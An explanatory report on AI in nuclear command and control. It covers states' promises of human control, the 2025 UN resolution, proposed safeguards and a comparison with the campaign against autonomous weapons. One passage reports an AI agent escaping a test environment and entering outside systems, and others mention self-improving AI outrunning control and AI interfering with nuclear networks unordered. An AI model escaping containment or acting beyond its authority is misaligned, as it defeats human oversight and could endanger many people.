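| | A faulty tool | An AI out of control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger starts | In nuclear command and the systems that feed it | In AI laboratories, or on any network the AI can reach |
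| Who has to act | Armed forces and nuclear-armed states | AI developers and the governments that regulate them |
| Main demands | Firebreaks, testing, disclosure, more decision time | Monitoring of self-improving AI, the ability to halt it, a slowdown |
| What would not be enough | Slower AI development while armed forces misuse existing tools | Rules for nuclear command alone |

They sometimes overlap. Rautenbach explained the failures of warning software with an idea from AI safety, the *alignment problem*, in which a machine follows its instructions exactly but doesn't do what its programmers wanted. He compared the programmers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures up a force that obeys him and then cannot stop it. AI safety organisations fear the same fault in much more capable systems. But Rautenbach concluded that the problem was rushed integration rather than AI itself, so he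 recommended changing nuclear policy.

There is a reasonable argument for a slowdown, because rules that suit today's software may fail against systems that can plan, break into networks and improve themselves. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside computer systems. Gryazin said this did not prove that a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but he took it as a sign that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. He also concluded that several layers of barriers should keep AI away from data and functions it has no authority to use. An AI safety organisation would add that it is easier to prevent such systems from being built than to keep them out of everything important.

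However, a slowdown would do nothing about the software already in use. A single faulty chip caused the false alarm of June 1980, and the misidentified Chinese cargo in 2026 involved an ordinary chatbot. AI Frontiers argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making humans more likely to start one, and that the fear of a runaway machine distracts from this risk. Slower progress could also delay uses that arms control specialists welcome. Shanahan mentions AI that could monitor treaty compliance or make warheads safer.

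The arms control groups have mostly left the slowdown out of their own demands. Kimball's list in Rome included human control, firebreaks, a change of nuclear posture and binding rules on autonomous weapons, but nothing on the pace of AI development. He came closer in his September editorial, where he repeated the developers' warning that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's control and predicted that self-improving AI would increase the risk of catastrophe. But the steps he recommended were still all for nuclear-armed states to take.

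IPPNW's account of its aims in Rome also omits the slowdown, and Shanahan wrote in 2025 that "the goal is not to halt AI adoption", although he meant adoption by the armed forces. Such statements leave out the slowdown more than they reject it. IPPNW helped to organise the assembly that called for the means to slow AI down, and Kimball later described the people behind that appeal as "prestigious". Meier goes further, quoting with approval the Pope's wish for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

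The nuclear disarmament groups have good tactical reasons not to call for slower AI development. Republican senators and Pentagon officials can accept a limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions, but many of them want American AI to advance as fast as possible. A group that also asked for slower development might lose their support for the launch limit. Nuclear specialists also have no particular authority on how quickly a laboratory should train its next model. This puts the AI safety organisations at a disadvantage, since they endorsed a demand for nuclear abolition in Rome and have since received little help with their own main demand.

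Some measures would help whether the danger is a faulty program or a hostile one. If the warning computers had no connection to the launch system, neither kind of program could reach the launch system through them, though either might still mislead the officer who works between the two. More decision time would help with that too. A president with hours to decide could telephone the other government and wait for the first reported impact before deciding whether to believe the warning.

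## What have nuclear-armed states agreed to, and did campaigners bring it about?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The declarations are political promises that governments could drop, and outsiders cannot check whether states are keeping them. The first declarations came before disarmament groups and AI safety organisations were campaigning on the subject, so campaigners can take little credit for the principle. They can more plausibly take credit for a UN resolution of December 2025, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

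### The first promises

Britain was the first nuclear-armed state to make a commitment, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. The government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. That August, in a joint paper to the NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October, and applied it to decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons.

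In 2023 the United States tried to get more governments to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It put the promise in the first draft of a political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines open to any state, but the version it launched that November had no nuclear clause. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected. They said in private that the promise might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. This worry, common among abolitionists, helped to remove a safeguard that most campaigners wanted.

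About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. It repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly and calls such control "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, then at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

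### The UN resolution

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as main sponsors, and all six belong to the TPNW. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not legally binding.

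The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina and Burundi. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No NATO member voted in favour, although Australia, a close American ally, did. In a separate vote, seven states opposed putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that they included the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

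The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted no, which *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes as unsurprising.

It is still odd that Britain and France opposed a text that quoted their own promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement for all three Western powers, stressed the NPT and an incremental approach to disarmament. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not mention this resolution and refers readers to the joint statement. American diplomats did complain there that disarmament had no shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control.

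The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international rules on AI. The US delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That hostility cannot explain the British and French votes, since neither country is among the five that the United Nations lists as opposing the companion resolution. Britain and France may have objected to the published policies, reports on how they carried them out and further debate the following year that the nuclear resolution added to their promise.

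Mexico had already weakened the text to win over the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt voted for it, but its delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition and that these states had still "elected to turn their back". Switzerland also voted in favour, but wanted the text to include more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical failings because it thought the wording might overstate the danger. Japan abstained on the whole text, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records all three speeches. Pakistan voted for the paragraph on technical failings, then abstained on the resolution.

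### The statements of 2026

More states made promises in the months around the vote. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that human beings must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons systems under their control. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan told the UN that it supported meaningful human control over nuclear use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

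The United States and Russia made their statements in national reports for the NPT review conference. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the country's leaders. France referred to its 2022 promise.

The conference then ended without an agreed document, so the treaty's members as a whole have not endorsed any of this. Even agreement would have achieved little, because the last draft, according to Kimball, only called on the five powers to hold a "constructive dialogue" that could make later arms control discussions easier. The American delegation said it had proposed talks among the five on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball thought the offer was too vague to produce results quickly, given how much the five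 arsenals differ.

### What the words cover

The promises sound alike, but they apply to different parts of the half hour between launch and impact.

| Who and when | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "informing and executing" decisions | Warning, advice and launch, wherever an action is "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | "the decision to use" | The leader's choice |
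| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems" | The whole system |
| India, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Use, and perhaps steps such as raising the alert level |
| Russia, 2026 | "a decisive role" for human judgement | The whole nuclear field, with room for machines beside people |
| United States, 2026 | "informing and executing" decisions | Warning, advice and launch, without "all actions critical" |

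The promise by Biden and Xi applies only while the American president is deciding, from about minute nine, when the president hears the options, to minute seventeen. Software could identify the missiles, estimate the certainty of an attack and rank the responses before minute nine without breaking the promise. It could also send the order and fire the weapons once the president had chosen. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, makes the same distinction between decisions to use nuclear weapons and the use of AI inside the command system.

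The Western wording of 2022 is much broader. "Informing" covers the officers who judge the warning and the commander who briefs the president, and "executing" covers the crews who carry out the order. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions qualify. A government could classify merging radar data as routine and leave it to a program.

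The American promise may also have weakened. In 2022 the government said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In 2026 it left out the words "all actions critical to". A lawyer could argue that one officer somewhere in the briefing process would satisfy the current wording. The omission may just be an editor's cut in a short national report.

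### Who proposed the language?

Governments made their promises in 2022, a year after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Washington make one. ICAN, the Council for a Livable World and the Future of Life Institute did not make their public demands until 2023. Specialists had been writing about the problem for longer, and SIPRI published studies of AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020. Officials may well have read these studies, but the three governments credited no outside group in the promise itself, which they described as "consistent with long-standing policy".

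According to the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the Normandy P5 talks, they began shortly before these promises but first covered catastrophic risks in general and only gradually turned to AI in nuclear command. In the framework that came out of the talks, the Institute and its partner cite the Biden-Xi statement as a precedent and claim no part in it.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, does claim a part in the agreement between Biden and Xi. It has held unofficial talks on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of these talks laid "the groundwork" for the agreement. Participants in such "Track II" talks speak for themselves, though they often know the officials who make policy.

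The dates fit, and Chinese experts who had discussed the idea for years could have explained it to their government. But Brookings is judging its own work, and the published accounts of the presidents' meeting do not credit the talks in their passages on AI. The agreement could also have come about more directly, because the American commission had recommended asking China for this promise and Dean had then done so in public. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) makes a more cautious claim, describing the talks as a place to test ideas before governments have fully formed their positions. If the talks did help, that would be a success for private diplomacy between experts and would provide little evidence about public campaigns.

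The UN resolution is the strongest evidence that campaigners had an influence. It came two years after their main demands, and all its sponsors had joined the treaty that ICAN helped to bring about. It begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025, the same month that the Nobel laureates met in Chicago.

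None of this shows that a campaign group suggested the resolution or wrote any of it. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate introduced the text by thanking other governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and named no campaign group. Such speeches last five minutes at most, so the omission is weak evidence that campaigners had no role. But governments had been raising the issue themselves. Austria and other states warned of AI-driven error and escalation in a paper for an NPT meeting in July 2023, before most of the joint declarations existed.

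The resolution may in turn have influenced the statements of 2026. The Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies, and within six months India, Russia and the United States had each published a sentence on theirs. But those passages do not mention the resolution, and NPT members write national reports for review conferences anyway.

Outside pressure is also hard to separate from work that governments pay for. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the research behind the European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), one of four studies of how nuclear powers think about AI in nuclear decisions. Germany's foreign ministry paid for SIPRI's 2025 report. When an official repeats an idea from such a study, the official's own ministry may have asked for the study.

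### Did states promise only what they already did?

A simpler explanation is that governments agreed to what they already wanted. Leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and generals distrust equipment they have not tested. In December 2024 Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing, even for some routine tasks. He reached this view without campaigners, although "currently" suggests that he might change his mind.

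The UN votes fit this explanation well. The Western powers were willing to describe their existing practice in their own words, but voted against a request to publish policies and report on them. When governments made these promises, none announced that it had cancelled or redesigned a system to comply. Such an announcement would be the clearest sign that a promise had changed something.

Still, this does not explain why China waited until November 2024 to make the joint statement if it required no sacrifice. A government that states a practice publicly has to explain itself if it later abandons it. The Trump administration was speeding up military AI and had let the Biden-era declaration on military use of AI stall, yet it chose to repeat the nuclear promise. Campaigners may have helped to make the promise awkward to drop. Any influence they had on that choice would show up in internal memos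 or in what officials say after they leave office, but little of either is public.

### Why nobody can check

Inspectors could check these promises only by examining the programs that detect attacks and plan responses. No nuclear power would willingly allow this, because anyone who understood the programs would know how to fool or disable them. An inspection would also go out of date with the next software update.

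A state that kept its promise could not prove it, even by giving inspectors full access to its code, because the promise is partly about how people behave. An inspector could confirm that a warning from the computer has to go through an officer before anyone is telephoned, but not that the officer would question the warning in a crisis.

China and the United States use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to software and technical applications. Americans use it for the whole infrastructure, including the parts that support planning and decisions. If the two governments exchanged lists of where they used AI in these systems, the lists might not cover the same things.

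This is one reason the more practical proposals aim at reassurance. The Future of Life Institute and its partner suggested that each of the five powers regularly audit its own systems and use two programs trained on different data for the same task, so that a disagreement between them would reveal an error. The five governments already share a glossary of nuclear terms, which could include AI, and senior officers could meet every two years. Rivals would have to take the audits on trust, but each country would still benefit if its own audit found a fault.

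### SIPRI's options

The SIPRI report of October 2025 gives governments more options. They could begin with a UN study that asks each state which uses of AI in nuclear systems worry it most, or revive the sentence that the United States dropped in 2023 and try to get every nuclear-armed state to sign it. Governments would give up little by taking these steps, but the result would be more statements like those that already exist.

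Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine that could deliver a warhead without further orders. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so a ban would not require anyone to scrap one. But Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and American diplomats complained that it had tested one while the First Committee was meeting. The ban might also have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. Many armed forces want such vehicles for conventional war and would resist a ban that covered them.

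Rules about behaviour look more promising, because other states can sometimes see whether a country obeys them. SIPRI's models are two US-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. A similar agreement today might require uncrewed vessels to keep away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A vessel that came too close would break the rule whatever software was steering it, so nobody would need to read the code. But a navy might have to reveal roughly where its submarine was in order to complain.

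The report also recommends adapting crisis hotlines to deal with AI. A government that saw something alarming could then at least ask about it, although hotlines would not let it verify anything in advance.

### The Brookings proposal and the official talks

A researcher from each side of the Brookings talks, one American and one Chinese, developed that idea in September 2026. Their Brookings paper, *Advancing human control of military AI*, sets out steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the main steps are to treat nuclear systems as a red line, require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

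*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government is attacking. A promise of human control over launches would not prevent this, since the AI might belong to a company or be doing something nobody had ordered. A hotline would give the accused government a chance to explain. But a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so the call would help most if the two sides had already agreed what evidence to exchange.

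Official talks have moved more slowly. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years. When President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only in general terms. In May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, reported that no further discussions had taken place. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons at his next meeting with Xi and to leave the details of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

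At that meeting, in Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That paper is from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, which runs the unofficial talks with Brookings. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, contains recommendations for a session planned for September. It is unclear whether officials have put nuclear command on the agenda.

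The five NPT nuclear powers have not gone even that far together. Their official dialogue on nuclear risk, held since 2009, did not cover AI as of early 2025. The Center for International Security and Strategy has proposed that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that Biden and Xi agreed on, and then promote it at the UN. China could still support this despite its abstention in 2025, since it may prefer a text it has helped to write. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

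Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* in November 2026. The paper is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about most other arms control. The centre doubts that treaties like those of the Cold War can work among three major nuclear powers, and has started a project to find smaller measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

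## How do these coalitions compare with the campaign against autonomous weapons?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2012, was asking governments to keep humans in control of weapons long before anyone lobbied Congress about AI and nuclear launches. Several of its founding members also worked on nuclear disarmament. Most states now support the treaty it wants, but governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 would not agree to negotiate it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, before most campaigners had asked them to.

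This makes the nuclear demand look far more successful. Part of the difference comes from comparing a promise with a treaty, and much of the rest comes from what states would have to give up to accept each demand.

### Four academics in Sheffield

In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to start discussing arms control for military robots, including a ban on armed autonomous machines, limits on remotely controlled ones, a ban on robot weapons in space and "a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons".

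The founders considered nuclear weapons from the start, but they were thinking about the vehicles that carried them. A government could have met their demand by putting a crew in every nuclear bomber and submarine while letting a computer give the order to attack. Read literally, the demand would also have outlawed ballistic missiles, which have no crew. Experts at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010 narrowed it to "new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems", which excluded existing missiles.

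The Berlin group came closer to the present nuclear demand in a footnote, which listed starting a war between states among the decisions that no machine should make. A computer that launched a nuclear first strike would be making that decision. But the group allowed possible exceptions where automation had "long been customary" or protected people from an immediate threat, and a defender of the Soviet Perimeter system might have claimed either. Lucy Suchman, who had helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the 1980s, endorsed the text, though not everyone at the workshop did.

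The academics wrote papers and talked to journalists, with little effect. Sharkey later said it had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel", according to Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

### A campaign built on the landmine model

Larger organisations later took an interest. On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven groups met in New York and agreed to form a campaign against autonomous weapons. They came from ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, now called PAX. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and a Japanese aid group, the Association for Aid and Relief, soon joined them on the steering committee.

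Many of these people had already worked on successful campaigns to ban other weapons. Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, and others had worked on the bans on cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Campaigners call this approach *humanitarian disarmament* because it starts from the harm a weapon does to people. At a conference the day before the public launch in April 2013, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that repeating these successes would take a wide coalition, a core group of friendly governments, and the support of the Red Cross and UN agencies. He thought blinding lasers were an especially good precedent because governments had banned them in 1995 without waiting for victims.

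The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) announced the demand, a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The founders gave four main reasons:

- A robot could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians for the military advantage it gained. The laws of war require both judgements.
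- If a robot killed someone unlawfully, it would be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer.
- Once one country deployed such weapons, others would feel they had to follow.
- Leaders who did not expect to lose soldiers might go to war more readily.

Goose thought a simpler moral objection would matter more in the end. He said most people felt that machines should not make life and death decisions, and he called this "the 'ugh' factor". He also wanted a human to be "meaningfully involved" in decisions to fire. In the same period, Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which the nuclear campaigners later borrowed.

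Four of the nine groups on the steering committee of the campaign against autonomous weapons also worked against nuclear weapons. Pugwash had done so since 1957, and the Women's International League sought "total and universal disarmament". PAX had a nuclear programme, and it helped to lead ICAN alongside Article 36 and the Women's International League. The campaign could therefore easily have included nuclear launches if its founders had wanted it to.

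### How AI researchers joined

One of ICRAC's founders was a roboticist, but most AI researchers had no contact with the campaign until July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute released its open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed by then, and several thousand more signed later. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also signed.

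The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This was narrower than the campaign's demand, because it left room for defensive systems. Their reasons also differed from the campaign's, as they said little about the laws of war and concentrated on an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. The researchers had a professional motive too. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists who do not want to build weapons, and feared that a public backlash against military AI would hurt the rest of their field.

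The signatories described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Campaigners soon took up the comparison, which appears in Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017). In 2018 the Institute organised a pledge in which individual researchers and companies, including Google DeepMind, promised to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons.

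AI researchers had a kind of influence in the campaign against autonomous weapons that they largely lack on nuclear launches. An armed force that wants a drone to recognise a tank needs people with their skills, and those people can refuse to help. Nuclear command has mostly run on older software from defence contractors, so a similar refusal would have stopped very little in 2015. It might stop more now that analysts and planners use commercial language models.

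### Thirteen years of talks

The campaign's first success came quickly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose members add separate agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. On 15 November 2013, its 117 members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons the following year. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* admitted that this seemed "underwhelming and unambitious", but no government had expressed concern about the subject until a year before. The campaign had grown to 48 groups in 23 countries. After the experts met, Sharkey (2014) declared in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had achieved the first part of its aims, since governments were finally discussing the matter.

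Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons continued to discuss autonomous weapons, but by 2017, according to Human Rights Watch, observers saw the process as "aiming low and going slow". In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The members decide everything by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block an agreement.

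Governments that wanted faster progress took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. On 1 November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Computer Weekly lists the five opponents as Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. China, Israel, Iran and North Korea were among the abstainers. The full Assembly then passed it with 152 votes in favour.

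The next year, votes in favour in the full Assembly rose to 166, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* records. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names Russia, Belarus and North Korea as the only opponents. Fifteen states abstained, including Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic countries as well as China and India. Countries with reason to fear a Russian attack may have wanted to keep the option of using these weapons.

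On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to its record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee vote earlier that year was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution called for the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A fourth resolution followed in the autumn of 2026, with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

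### Geneva, November 2026

The campaigners hoped the convention's review conference, which began on 16 November 2026, would finally start negotiations. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding agreement. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said only about a dozen opposed one, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

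Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute about whether the European Union could speak, so delegates spent the whole week in informal sessions. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but its account is consistent with the news agencies' reports.

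Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every important phrase had an alternative in square brackets beside it. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the conference had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

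The loss of the word "negotiate" mattered less than the reaction to it suggested, because any negotiation inside the convention would also have needed consensus, so Russia and the United States would have kept their veto either way. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" did more damage, because that was the only phrase that specified what the agreement should contain. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

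Two of the critics in Geneva had worked on the issue of nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments were content "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

### Why the campaign left nuclear launches out

The campaign's founders asked for human control of "targeting and attack decisions on the battlefield" and made no demand about nuclear launches. They do not seem to have explained the omission publicly. One reason may be that the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers conventional weapons. Nuclear-armed states already resist disarmament talks in forums set up for that purpose, and they were unlikely to welcome the subject in this one.

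The forum cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the founders chose their demand before they had a forum. Even after the convention took up the issue in late 2013, they wrote that it did not really matter whether a ban came through Geneva or through a separate treaty.

Their legal argument probably mattered more. They objected to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers as a person can. A nuclear weapon used on a city kills both, whether a person or a machine orders the launch. If the campaign had demanded that only humans launch nuclear weapons, it might have seemed to accept that a human could launch them lawfully. Diplomats from states without nuclear weapons raised the same fear in 2023, when they objected to a nuclear clause in the American declaration on military AI.

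The groups that worked on both subjects also had another nuclear campaign to work on. In March 2013, seven weeks before the campaign against autonomous weapons launched in London, Norway hosted the first intergovernmental conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which began the process that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN and its partners were asking governments to outlaw the weapons. A rule about who gives the launch order would have seemed minor by comparison, and in 2013 hardly any government was proposing to let a machine give it.

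This division of labour left a gap. A crewless submarine that carried a nuclear warhead and chose when to attack would be an autonomous weapon, but a protocol on conventional weapons would not obviously cover it. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use might not cover it either, if the human decided weeks before the attack, when the submarine left port. ICRAC called for a ban on such vehicles in 2009. The Stockholm institute SIPRI made a very similar proposal in 2025, after Russia had spent years developing the Poseidon drone.

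### The two efforts side by side

| | Autonomous weapons | AI and nuclear launches |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | One campaign with a steering committee; 48 groups in 2013 and more than 200 today | No single campaign; nuclear groups, AI safety organisations, laureates and churches cooperate on particular projects |
| Demand | At first a complete ban; now a treaty that bans some weapons and regulates others | Ranges from a human launch decision to no AI in nuclear command at all |
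| Legal or moral basis | Protection of civilians; machines should not decide to kill | Prevention of a nuclear war that starts by mistake or in haste |
| Forum | The convention in Geneva, and the General Assembly since 2023 | Congress, national statements, NPT conferences, the General Assembly and unofficial talks |
| States opposed | About a dozen reject a binding treaty, including Russia, the United States and Israel | Few defend launch by machine, but six nuclear-armed states voted against the 2025 resolution |
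| Funding | Donations to the campaign and the work of member groups' staff | Nuclear foundations, AI safety donors, universities, the Church and some governments |
| Results | Thirteen years of talks, guiding principles, four Assembly resolutions, no treaty | Promises from seven nuclear-armed states, an American policy statement in law, one Assembly resolution, no treaty |

The campaign against autonomous weapons is much better organised than the nuclear coalitions. It has members who agree to support one demand, a committee that makes decisions and staff who attend every meeting in Geneva. Human Rights Watch coordinated it from 2012 to 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*. The nuclear coalitions have no comparable structure. The same few people organised the assemblies in Chicago and Rome, while a largely separate group of specialists worked on firebreaks and another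 group lobbied Congress.

An advantage of the looser arrangement is that the Arms Control Association could ask for technical barriers and IPPNW for abolition without either having to win a vote in a shared committee. But a minister who asked the groups what they wanted would get a different answer from each. Nobody was responsible for making sure governments heard the same request year after year, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has done for autonomous weapons.

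The money also comes from different places. In its first year the campaign against autonomous weapons asked the public for donations and relied on staff from its member groups, such as its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch. The nuclear projects depended more on a few large foundations, and some of the newest money came from AI safety donors. The Future of Life Institute took an interest in both subjects, but the campaign against autonomous weapons had its founders, its demand and its forum before the Institute existed.

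The two moral arguments sometimes lead to different conclusions. If an autonomous weapon became better than any soldier at sparing civilians, the legal case against it would weaken, but many people would still object to a machine deciding whom to kill. A more accurate nuclear warning system would weaken the case against automation more directly, because the objection there is the risk of a mistaken war rather than an offence to human dignity. This may be why the nuclear groups disagree so much about warning software, while the autonomous weapons campaigners were "all broadly agreed" that attacks need human control, as Richard Moyes of Article 36 put it in his summary of a 2013 workshop. Moyes added that agreement became harder beyond that point.

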